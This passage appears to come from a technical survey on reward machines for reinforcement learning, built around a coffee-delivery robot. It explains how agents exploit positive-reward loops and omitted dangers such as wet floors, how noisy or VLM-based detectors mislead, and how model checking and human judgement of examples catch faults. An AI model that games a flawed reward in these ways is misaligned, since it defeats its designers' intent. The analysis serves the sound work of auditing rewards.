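| "no coffee" to "has coffee" | 0.2 | Fetching coffee is progress, and an early reward speeds up learning |
| "has coffee" to "no coffee", on s | 0 | A robot that has spilled its coffee needs to fetch more |
| "has coffee" to "done" | 1 | Delivery is the goal, so it earns five times as much as fetching |

But the first two arrows form a loop, and the robot earns 0.2 each time it goes around. Whether repeating the loop is worth more than a delivery depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, so later rewards count for less.

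Say that the robot has just filled its cup, the office is ten steps away, and spilling the coffee and fetching more also takes ten steps. Delivering the coffee is worth γ¹⁰. Going round the loop forever is worth

0.2 × (γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …) = 0.2γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰).

The loop is worth more when 0.2 / (1 − γ¹⁰) is greater than 1. This happens when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, which means γ is greater than about 0.978.

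| Discount factor | Value of delivering | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.978 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

Parac and colleagues train their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, at which the coffee robot maximizes its reward by never delivering. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. With no discounting and 500 steps left, the robot earns the most by refilling its cup 49 times and delivering on the last step, for a total of 10.8 instead of 1. If it can tip out its coffee beside the machine and refill the cup in two steps, then at every discount factor, looping is worth more than delivering.

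A perfect reader would notice that the loop has a positive total, but would also need the discount factor and a map to know whether the robot will use it. A simple repair is to give the spill arrow a reward of −0.2. The robot then loses 0.2 before it can earn 0.2 back, so the loop never produces a net gain.

People make this kind of mistake. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked experts to write rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. One expert chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The expert said these values ranked the four situations from worst to best, but under them the agent's best policy was to stay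 at the water and drink forever.

Leaving the water is risky because the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent arrives without being thirsty only 39% of the time. Otherwise it has to walk back, hungry and thirsty, and lose 1 on every step.

### What the diagram leaves out

Minimising the number of states can remove a failure state when the data contain no failures. A perfect reader would still notice that it is missing, because the instruction mentions wet floors but no arrow leads to "failed". If w is listed as a proposition but no guard uses it, that is another clue.

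A proposition that nobody defined leaves no clue in the diagram. Suppose a robot carries hot coffee along a busy corridor, and neither the instruction nor the propositions mention people. The diagram matches the instruction, and a robot that bumps into someone earns the same reward as one that doesn't. An auditor would have to learn about this danger from accident reports, a visit to the building or someone who works there.

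Comparisons can reveal a missing proposition if the owner watches recordings of the runs. Two runs can have the same trace even though the robot bumps into someone in only one of them. If the owner prefers the gentler run, no automaton that uses the existing propositions can fit that preference, because it gives both runs the same reward. A learner that tolerates mistakes might discard the preference as noise, so an auditor should ask to see any pairs of runs where the owner preferred one even though their traces were identical.

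Omissions are common in published reward functions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues listed things that matter in driving, such as obeying the law, fuel use and the passengers' experience, and compared the list with ten reward functions for self-driving cars. They judged that all ten left out at least one item, though they acknowledge that this judgment was subjective. They could see the omissions because their list didn't come from the reward functions.

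### Noisy detectors

Even a correct machine stays in the "has coffee" state if the detector misses a puddle, and ends the task on a dry floor if the detector gives a false alarm.

Parac and colleagues designed their method, Prob-IRM, to learn reward machines from unreliable labels. It works as follows:

1. Each proposition has a sensor with known error rates. The program uses them, and how common the event is, to turn each reading into a probability.
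2. From every recorded run, it draws ten possible traces according to these probabilities. Traces that come up more often count for more.
3. It searches for a machine that balances short rules against the traces it gets wrong.
4. While the agent acts, the program tracks a belief, which is a probability for each machine state.
5. If these beliefs often disagree with how runs really ended, the program learns a new machine.

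The first step shows why an accurate sensor can still mislead. In one of their examples, two of the 108 squares in an office have a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time. When it reports a coffee machine, though, it is right only 65% of the time, because false alarms from the other 106 squares add up.

Parac and colleagues tested three levels of sensor accuracy, with 100%, 90% or 80% of detections correct. In most tests, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy. Prob-IRM learned to bring coffee to an office, with or without mail, about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer. It also solved three tasks in WaterWorld. ISA, which assumes that all labels are correct, did much worse once the labels were noisy.

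These noise levels are milder than they sound, because with two coffee machines on 108 squares, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its detections to be correct. Even at that level, Prob-IRM had trouble with longer tasks. It did well when the agent had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four and very badly with five. If a sampled trace has an 80% chance of including each event, only about 33% of traces will include all five.

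With several noisy sensors, the learned machine did better than the correct, handwritten one. The handwritten machine had a direct arrow from the start to success, which false alarms could trigger, so the estimated probability of success gradually rose until some runs ended too early. The learned machine slowed that rise. An auditor who replaced it with the handwritten machine would therefore have made the agent perform worse.

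A belief can also be wrong in ways that no diagram shows. In another example, a robot's sensor reports a coffee machine, and the robot stays in place for two more steps. The program treats each repeated reading as new evidence, so its belief that the robot has coffee rises from 65% to 96%. Prob-IRM bases rewards on changes in belief, so a coffee robot could in principle earn part of its delivery reward by standing where the office sensor gives a false reading, but Parac and colleagues found little practical effect in their experiments.

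Other detectors were trained on 1,000 random runs and scored with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real events that the detector finds. The coffee detector averaged 0.94, but the detector for the squares the robot must avoid averaged only 0.59, the lowest of the eight. If both shares were equal, a score of 0.59 would mean the detector missed 41% of the dangerous squares. Agents performed worse with these detectors, including agents that had the correct machine.

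### Detectors built from AI models

In RM-VLM, a language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model decides from images which propositions are true. Parac and Ardon had the language model write ten machines for each of 12 tasks, and 114 of the 120 matched an expert's. The other six were malformed in ways a careful reader could find, such as two transitions applying at once.

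The detectors were less reliable. The table shows their results for a robot arm that handles a drawer, a window and a cube.

| Proposition | How often it is true | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| The drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| The window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| The drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| The window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

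The average accuracy is 85.7%, but the last detector is less accurate than a program that always answers "not fully open", which would be right 63.9% of the time.

One task was to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. Agents succeeded in 53% of runs with the model's labels and in 97% with the true labels. Both groups used a machine written by an expert, so the difference came entirely from labeling errors, which someone who read only the diagram would have had no reason to expect. The size of the drop also depended on the training algorithm, since a different one reached 92% with the same faulty labels.

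Even rare labeling errors can lead to the wrong machine state. In a separate test, Parac and Ardon randomly flipped correct labels from a grid world. When the program treated every label as true, flipping 0.5% of them led to the wrong state in 15% of runs on one task and 11% on another. Flipping 2% raised those figures to 46% and 37%. The first task's figures are roughly what we would expect if each run had about 30 labels that mattered, since 1 − 0.995³⁰ is 14% and 1 − 0.98³⁰ is 45%.

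Tracking a belief reduced the harm. At 2%, agents on the first task succeeded in 79% of runs instead of 55%. But the method needs each detector's error rates, which someone has to measure by comparing its output with correct labels.

Neural reward machines also learn what to detect. They use a neural network as the detector and store the automaton as tables of probabilities, so a program can adjust the network until the predicted rewards match the observed ones. In the original version, people still had to supply the automaton. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method that learns the automaton and the detector together from raw observations and rewards. Its agents generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary neural memory, but the paper doesn't report how often the detectors were right.

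The symbols in such a machine have no names, so an auditor has to work out what they mean. An arrow might require "symbol 3", and the auditor would have to look at the images that trigger it to tell whether it stands for wet floors, shiny floors or the cleaner's yellow sign. The network is also pushed towards choosing one symbol per step, so a wet office would need its own symbol, separate from "office" and "wet floor". Machines with 5 and 30 states earned almost the same reward, so choosing a machine by its performance doesn't favour the version a person could read.

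### Why high average accuracy can miss rare dangers

Suppose that in one of every 500 recorded runs the robot carries coffee into a wet office, and that it touches no wet floor in the other 499. The altered reward machine for the coffee task gives the right reward on those 499 runs, so its error rate is only 0.2%, even though it is wrong about every dangerous run.

A random test could easily miss this. In the earlier example, accepting a machine with an error rate of up to 1% took 369 traces. The chance that none of them includes a wet office is 0.998³⁶⁹, or about 48%. A tester would need about 1,500 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

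Training can make a case that is rare in the recordings common. People who steered the robot for the recordings may have avoided wet offices, but if the robot earns its full reward there, the reward gives it no incentive to avoid them. If the office floor is wet on 5% of runs, the trained robot could enter a wet office on all of those runs, 25 times as often as in the recordings.

Detectors have the same problem. In a 3D game that Parac and Ardon used, the agent picked up objects of various colours and shapes. Each proposition was true in only about 1% of frames, so a detector that never reported anything would have been about 99% accurate. The vision-language model's accuracy rounded to 100%, although it missed 3% of the events. For the coffee robot, an auditor should therefore ask what share of wet floors the detector finds, and on which kinds of floor.

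Looking for difficult situations may not be enough either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that selects driving scenes in which a reward function might go wrong. In simulations, it helped a designer more than choosing scenes at random or by how hard they looked. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

### Mistakes in the comparisons

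A learner can faithfully reproduce a person's mistake. If the owner's recordings come from a camera that doesn't show the office floor, a delivery to a wet office looks as good as any other, and the learner returns the altered reward machine for the coffee task.

A reader will find the faulty arrow by checking the diagram against the instruction, but will find nothing wrong by checking it against the comparisons. Even after finding the arrow, the reader may not know whether the learner made a mistake or the owner changed their mind. If the owner also wrongly believes that wet office floors are safe, and says so in the instruction, even a perfect reader will approve the machine.

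Asking each question twice helps only with careless slips. If the owner gives a wrong answer 5% of the time at random, both answers will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But the owner can't see the floor on camera either time, so asking again won't fix mistakes caused by the poor view. To catch those, the auditor needs to see what the owner saw and get a judgement from someone with a better view.

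Some mistakes may be systematic. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who gave feedback to a learning agent tended to judge each action by itself and ignore how rewards would add up. The experts in their own study often did the same.

### Whether people find faults in reward functions

No experiment seems to have measured how many faults people find by reading a reward function. The closest evidence comes from people who wrote reward functions and had good reason to check them.

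The experts in Booth and colleagues' study were 30 researchers and students with reinforcement learning experience. They had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and could train agents to test their choices. Those whose agents scored in the top ten earned a bonus. Even so, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one arrangement of the grid.

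This may be because, in the transcripts, 83% of the experts judged how good each situation was by itself as they worked, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert who did mention it warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that situation. Under that function, the agent's best policy when the food was far away was to stay hungry.

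The faults also depended on the layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions were valid, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners. The reward values were the same in both cases, so a reader would have needed the map to tell which reward functions would fail.

Half of the experts in the study noticed what they thought was a mistake at least once and changed their numbers, so the study doesn't show that experts can't see errors. The experts were also trying to make the agent learn quickly, which an auditor doesn't have to do, and a fresh reader might catch faults that a designer overlooks.

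Published work has similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked for nine of the reward functions they examined. Seven gave the crash a higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than they estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, though one was for a racing game. Many had appeared at leading conferences and in leading journals, so reviewers had presumably read them.

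The researchers found these faults by choosing two trips that everyone would rank the same way and calculating the rewards. This suggests that auditors should calculate rewards for specific traces as well as read the diagram. Better notation might also help. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people specified tasks about equally well with goals and with rewards, but overwhelmingly preferred goals. The paper names reward machines as a promising way to make rewards easier to use.

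### Repairing an error once someone finds it

Automata have an advantage here. The fault in the altered coffee machine is in two of its 32 entries, and correcting their guards doesn't change the other 30. We can also tell that the repair affects exactly the traces in which the robot first touches a wet floor when it carries coffee into the office.

Correcting a neural reward model, which scores behaviour with a large network, would require collecting examples of wet offices and retraining it, because it has no arrow to edit. Retraining could change its scores for unrelated behaviour. Someone could test for such changes but couldn't list them by comparing two tables.

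Named propositions also help people locate errors in the detectors, which the diagram doesn't show. Parac and Ardon could test each detector separately and see that "the window is fully open" was the weakest. When they asked the vision-language model to judge whether the whole task was complete, agents succeeded in only 9% of runs on the task with the drawer, window and locks, and there was no separate score for the window that might have helped explain the failures. Learning the symbols along with the automaton loses much of this advantage, because a tester can't check a detector without knowing what it is supposed to detect.

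A repair may not last if the program keeps learning. Prob-IRM can replace its machine during training, and the new one may misclassify traces that the old one got right. Parac and colleagues construct an example in which visiting either of two places completes the task. The program keeps switching between a machine that accepts only the first place and one that accepts only the second, because the penalty for ignoring the less common kind of run is smaller than the penalty for adding an arrow. They consider endless switching unlikely in practice, since each switch eventually takes far more runs than the one before. Still, an auditor who corrects the coffee robot's delivery arrow should make sure the program can't overwrite it, or recheck the machine whenever it changes.

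## Checking the automaton with tools and test cases

A program can check a reward automaton each time it changes, so people don't have to recheck the whole machine by eye. Because the automaton has finitely many states and labels, the program can answer some questions about it for every possible trace, however long. This approach, called model checking, can find faults that a reader would miss in a large diagram, provided someone can state what counts as a fault.

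### Checks that need little input

A program can list every machine state that a trace can reach. It begins at the start state and follows each entry in the table once, which takes at most 32 steps for the coffee robot. If "failed" isn't on the list, the machine has no working prohibition. But this check is weak, because 65,536 automata fit the owner's comparisons on dry floors, and it would reject only the 6,561 with no arrow to "failed". It would pass the other 58,975, only one of which is right.

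A program can also check for loops with a positive total reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that intermediate rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if the machine has no such loops and the final reward exceeds everything an agent can collect without finishing. In successive rounds, the program calculates the most reward available from each state within one transition, then two, and so on, without discounting. If no loop has a positive total, repeating a state can't increase the reward, so in a four-state machine these totals stop rising after three rounds. In the version of the coffee machine that gives 0.2 for fetching coffee and nothing for spilling it, the total from "no coffee" rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in the fourth round, which shows that there is a loop with a positive total. With a reward of −0.2 for a spill, it stays at 1.2.

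### Checking a stated rule

Suppose the owner states that a robot that touches a wet floor before delivering must not earn the reward, either on that step or later. Checking this rule requires memory, so we write it as a small automaton that reads each label together with the reward the coffee machine gives for it:

| Rule state | Dry step, no reward | Wet step, no reward | Dry step, reward | Wet step, reward |
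|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry so far | dry so far | touched water | delivered | violation |
| touched water | touched water | touched water | violation | violation |

"Delivered" and "violation" are final. The program now runs both automata side by side, which is called the product construction. Each state of the product is a pair (u, v), where u is a machine state and v is a rule state. If η is the transition function of the rule automaton, a label L leads from (u, v) to

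(δ(u, L), η(v, L, σ(u, L))).

The machine satisfies the rule if no trace leads from the starting pair to a pair that contains "violation". With |U| machine states, |V| rule states and p propositions, the program examines at most |U| × |V| × 2^p entries, or 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 for the coffee robot. If it searches one-step traces first, then two-step traces and so on, the first violation it finds is as short as any.

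| Machine | Pairs reached | Shortest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coffee machine | 4 | none |
| Altered coffee machine | 5 | {c}, {o, w} |
| REMAP's second proposal | 6 | {w}, {c}, {o} |
| Hierarchy with the context ¬w, flattened | 7 | {w}, {c}, {o} |

The last machine is the one in which every part looked right on its own.

Automated checking stays fast on larger machines. The machine for four deliveries has 82 states, including "failed". Two propositions per delivery and one for wet floors give 512 labels, so the product has at most 82 × 4 × 512 = 167,936 entries. A computer can examine these in well under a second. A person checking by hand would have to confirm that all 80 arrows to "failed" are there.

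The number of labels is a bigger obstacle, because 30 propositions allow more than a billion labels. Programs can often avoid listing them by working with the guards instead, using a constraint solver to find which guards can hold together. Checking rules one at a time also helps. Combining ten rules with four states each into a single product would give over a million combinations of states, but checking them separately takes only ten small searches.

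### Finding a trace that separates two automata

The product construction also shows whether two reward automata are equal. The program pairs their states and looks for a reachable pair in which the same label earns different rewards. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that such products can also pick out the traces that two automata both accept, or that only one accepts. The faster Hopcroft–Karp algorithm skips any pair whose equality follows from earlier pairs. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes this algorithm in detail.

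An auditor does not need to read the learner's own diagram if a program can confirm that a clearer machine gives the same rewards. For example, the learner can use the three-state coffee machine, which merges "done" and "failed" into "finished", while the auditor reads the four-state machine, which keeps them separate. A program can confirm that the two machines give the same rewards by examining four pairs of states.

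If the machines differ, searching traces in order of length finds a shortest one that distinguishes them. For the original and altered coffee machines, it is {c}, {o, w}. To find a limit on the length of such a trace, we can pool the n states of one machine with the m states of the other and group the states that no trace of up to k steps can distinguish. Each time k rises by one, either at least one group splits or no group ever splits again. The pool can't split into more than n + m groups, so any difference appears within n + m − 1 steps. If the machines output a verdict at each state instead of a reward on each transition, the limit is n + m − 2. For two four-state machines, these limits are seven and six steps respectively.

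These searches can return traces that no robot could produce because, as Xu and colleagues observed, machines that encode the same reward may still differ on such traces. In the coffee robot's training building, {c}, {o, w} is one such trace. An owner might not know how to judge it, and the answer would not affect training there.

To leave out impossible traces, the program adds a model of the environment to the product. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) combines a simplified model of a robot with an automaton for its instructions in this way. To compare two reward machines, the program tracks the robot's position and the state of both machines. The robot may have to walk a long way between the coffee machine and the office, so the seven-step limit no longer applies. For two four-state reward machines on a 12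 by 9 grid, the limit becomes 1,728 steps, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues.

In the training building, this search would find no difference between the original and altered machines. If the map allowed the office floor to be wet, the search would return a route on which they differ. An auditor should run the search with and without the map, since the map could be wrong or the robot could move to another building.

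### How many questions the owner has to answer

Each comparison has three possible answers, so ten comparisons can separate at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 automata. To identify one automaton out of 65,536, the owner therefore needs at least 11 comparisons in the worst case, and 11 is enough only if the answers split the candidates fairly evenly. If the owner always compares a new trace with one known to succeed, only two answers are possible and the minimum rises to 16.

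The eight comparisons that settled the matter earlier are consistent with this. Each could have left either a quarter or three quarters of the candidates, depending on the owner's answer, and the owner happened to give the answer that left only a quarter every time.

A rule can settle many entries at once. If the owner states that any step on a wet floor before delivery leads to failure, all eight free entries must lead to "failed", and only the correct automaton is left.

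*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes how to use rules while learning the automaton. Each rule states that two sequences of labels are interchangeable. The program checks a proposed automaton against every rule, from every state, before showing it to the teacher. If the automaton breaks a rule, it gives different outputs for two traces that should have the same output, and the program can find out which is wrong by asking the teacher one question.

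The coffee robot's owner could state that nothing after a wet floor matters, which makes the trace {w}, {c} interchangeable with {w}. REMAP's second proposal breaks this rule because it accepts {w}, {c}, {o} but not {w}, {o}. The owner would then only have to judge one of those two traces, instead of having to come up with a counterexample.

A mistaken rule can also do more damage than a mistaken comparison. Suppose the detector reports w for the damp mat at the building's entrance, which the owner doesn't mind the robot crossing. The rule would fail every run in which the robot comes in from outside. An owner who looked at a few affected runs would probably notice the mistake.

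### Having people judge examples

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called pick that finds such examples automatically. It is for people who ask a language model to write something formal and can't easily tell whether the result is right. They tried it on regular expressions (patterns that a piece of text must match), access policies (rules about who may view or change what) and formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). The tool works as follows:

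1. A language model writes several candidates from the user's description, usually about four.
2. The program groups candidates that mean the same thing and looks for examples that some groups accept and others reject.
3. The user sees two examples at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it as unsure.
4. Each judgement counts for or against every candidate. Two counts against a candidate normally eliminate it. Rejecting an example never counts in a candidate's favour, so a candidate can't win just because the others lost.
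5. The process ends when one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

Each condition in the experiments on regular expressions and access policies had 50 participants recruited online. A control group chose directly from the list of candidates. Two other groups judged examples, one with the list in view and one without it. The table shows the percentage who reached the right answer.

| Problem | Chose from the list | Examples and list | Examples only |
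|---|---|---|---|
| Words with b in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to a gradebook | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples did better on every problem, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Showing them the candidates as well made no significant difference. Of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the first problem and the dates problem.

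Part of the gain on the dates problem may come from the tool's tendency to eliminate every candidate, which was the right answer there. In the access-policy study, people who used pick were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no candidate, even though one was correct. For a safety audit, wrongly rejecting every policy is still better than approving one that is slightly wrong.

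For LTL, people using the tool pick, who were not assumed to have any training, were right 56% of the time. In two earlier studies of similar problems, people who knew LTL were right 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours pick, because the people in the earlier studies had to write the formulas themselves, while pick's candidates always included a correct one.

The number of judgements was manageable. Participants who reached the right LTL formula made a median of eight judgements with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. Four perfect yes-or-no questions could separate nine candidates, so protecting against careless mistakes added about ten judgements. Narrowing 65,536 automata down to one would take at least 16 perfect judgements, and probably several times as many in practice, so it makes sense to use any known rules to eliminate candidates first.

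#### Would it work for reward automata?

The technical part of the tool should also work for finite reward automata. It needs a formal language in which programs can combine expressions, decide whether two are equivalent, and generate examples where they differ, and these automata allow all three.

It is less clear that people would judge the examples as well. Prasad and colleagues used short strings, single access requests and sequences of coloured lights, and they note that examples have to be small and self-contained. They left out database queries partly because a person has to check the result against a whole database. A robot's trace can be similarly hard to check, since the owner may need a map to understand it and a realistic route could take hundreds of steps. A program could show only the steps where the label changes, but it would have to keep any repetitions that affect the reward.

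The participants also had a written description to check each example against, whereas the coffee robot's owner may never have decided whether a wet office is acceptable. Judging {c}, {o, w} would usefully force the owner to decide, but an experiment can't score that answer as right or wrong in the same way.

Distinguishing traces also can't expose mistakes that all the candidates share. If every candidate rewards deliveries to a wet office, no comparison between them will show that case. When only one candidate is left, pick can continue with examples that the candidate accepts or rejects, but randomly chosen examples may miss a rare danger.

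Tool feedback may help more when people don't have to think of examples themselves. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, they did have to, and the feedback did not clearly improve accuracy. In contrast, pick asks people only to recognise good and bad examples, and Prasad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that recognising something is generally easier than producing it.

### Language models as translators and checkers

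An owner who can't write a rule as an automaton could ask a language model to do it. Bayat and colleagues tested this with 897 distinct, randomly generated LTL formulas, each described in English in several ways. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system built for such translations. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked three models to construct automata for both textbook problems and problems the researchers had invented. Parac and Ardon repeated their test of generated reward machines with the propositions supplied. The table shows how often the results had the right meaning.

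| Source | Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | English to LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% |
| Bayat and colleagues | English to LTL | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot instructions to LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | English to LTL, in context | purpose-built system | 27.8% |
| Shelat and colleagues | Familiar automata | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast | 84–90% |
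| Shelat and colleagues | New automata | the same three | 21–59% |
| Parac and Ardon | Reward machines, propositions supplied | Gemma 4 31B | 100% |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Newer models may do better. The perfect score was for short, clearly worded tasks, while randomly generated formulas can be stranger than anything an owner would ask for. In Bayat and colleagues' test, human reviewers had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

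Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the target formula became more complex. They measured complexity partly by the size of the automaton corresponding to each formula. With their other measures held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in this size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The length of the English text mattered much less. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly found that models handled most requirements well but persistently failed on a few, which didn't always look difficult. An owner therefore can't assume that a short, simple sentence is safe to translate.

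Parac and Ardon got better results by splitting the task. When they asked for one machine per independent subtask and had a program combine them with a product, all 120 results matched the expert's, compared with 87 when they asked for a single machine. Three tasks with several valid orders failed every time with a single machine. They checked for matches by comparing accepting sequences of up to 15 labels. Under the limit for machines that output verdicts, this test guarantees that two machines are equivalent only if they have at most 17 states in total, so searching the full product of the two machines would be safer.

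A translation can pass automatic checks and still have the wrong meaning. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* tests, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. More than half of all the outputs therefore passed these checks but were wrong.

Language models can also explain a formula to the user. In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program with fixed grammatical rules translates the formula back into English, and the user has to confirm that sentence before the robot acts. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the sentence from the fixed rules, which avoids a second translation error. However, Bayat and colleagues haven't measured how often users notice a wrong formula, and English translations didn't significantly help the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

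None of these studies measured how often a language model finds a planted fault in a reward machine. Shelat and colleagues did test whether models could repair their own automata, and found that hints helped with shallow errors but often failed when the whole structure was wrong. A model that checks another model's work may misread the instruction in the same way. It is safer to use a language model to suggest rules and suspicious cases, and an exact search to do the checking.

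#### When people review generated machines

Creus Castanyer and colleagues list where people intervened while a language model wrote reward machines for their experiments. They did so in three of the seven groups of tasks:

- In a task with a locked door, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key. A person asked for the missing transition.
- In a maze of rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding progress such as entering a new room.
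- In tasks for a robot arm, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the numbers but kept the events.

The case of the dropped key shows that a reviewer can find a missing arrow. But the problem with the robot arm apparently became clear from the agent's behaviour, which an auditor can't observe before training. The list also doesn't show how many faults the reviewers missed. No person corrected any of the 1,000 machines that a language model had scored. The researchers suggest that formal verification could reduce the need for human reviewers in the future.

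### What the tools still need from people

Exact searches can replace much of the reading, but people still have to supply the requirements. Somebody has to state that wet floors matter before a program can look for violations, and decide which of two automata is right when they differ. If nobody mentions that the robot shouldn't bump into people, every check can pass even if the automaton allows collisions. The human task therefore changes from reading a diagram to stating requirements and judging cases, and people can make mistakes in both.

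An owner could state the same requirements and judge the same cases for a neural reward model, but a successful check would usually cover less. For the correct coffee machine, the search for wet-floor violations examines four pairs with eight labels each, and those 32 entries cover every trace of every length. Programs can prove some properties of small neural networks, but testers of a large one mostly have to rely on samples. Random runs can easily miss a rare danger such as a wet office, and a correct score on a run that includes one wouldn't guarantee a correct score on the next.

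Automata are also easier to check than neural models after an update. When a learning algorithm replaces an automaton, a program can repeat every rule check and find a shortest trace on which the old and new versions differ. Testers have to sample a retrained neural model's behavior again and may miss the change.

Tools can check the machine even when no one can read its diagram, but the usefulness of the check depends on the labels. A proof that the machine never rewards the sequence {c}, {o, w} won't help if the detector misses the puddle and reports {o} instead of {o, w}. This kind of checking also requires a machine with finitely many configurations, so it doesn't extend to machines with two or more unlimited counters.
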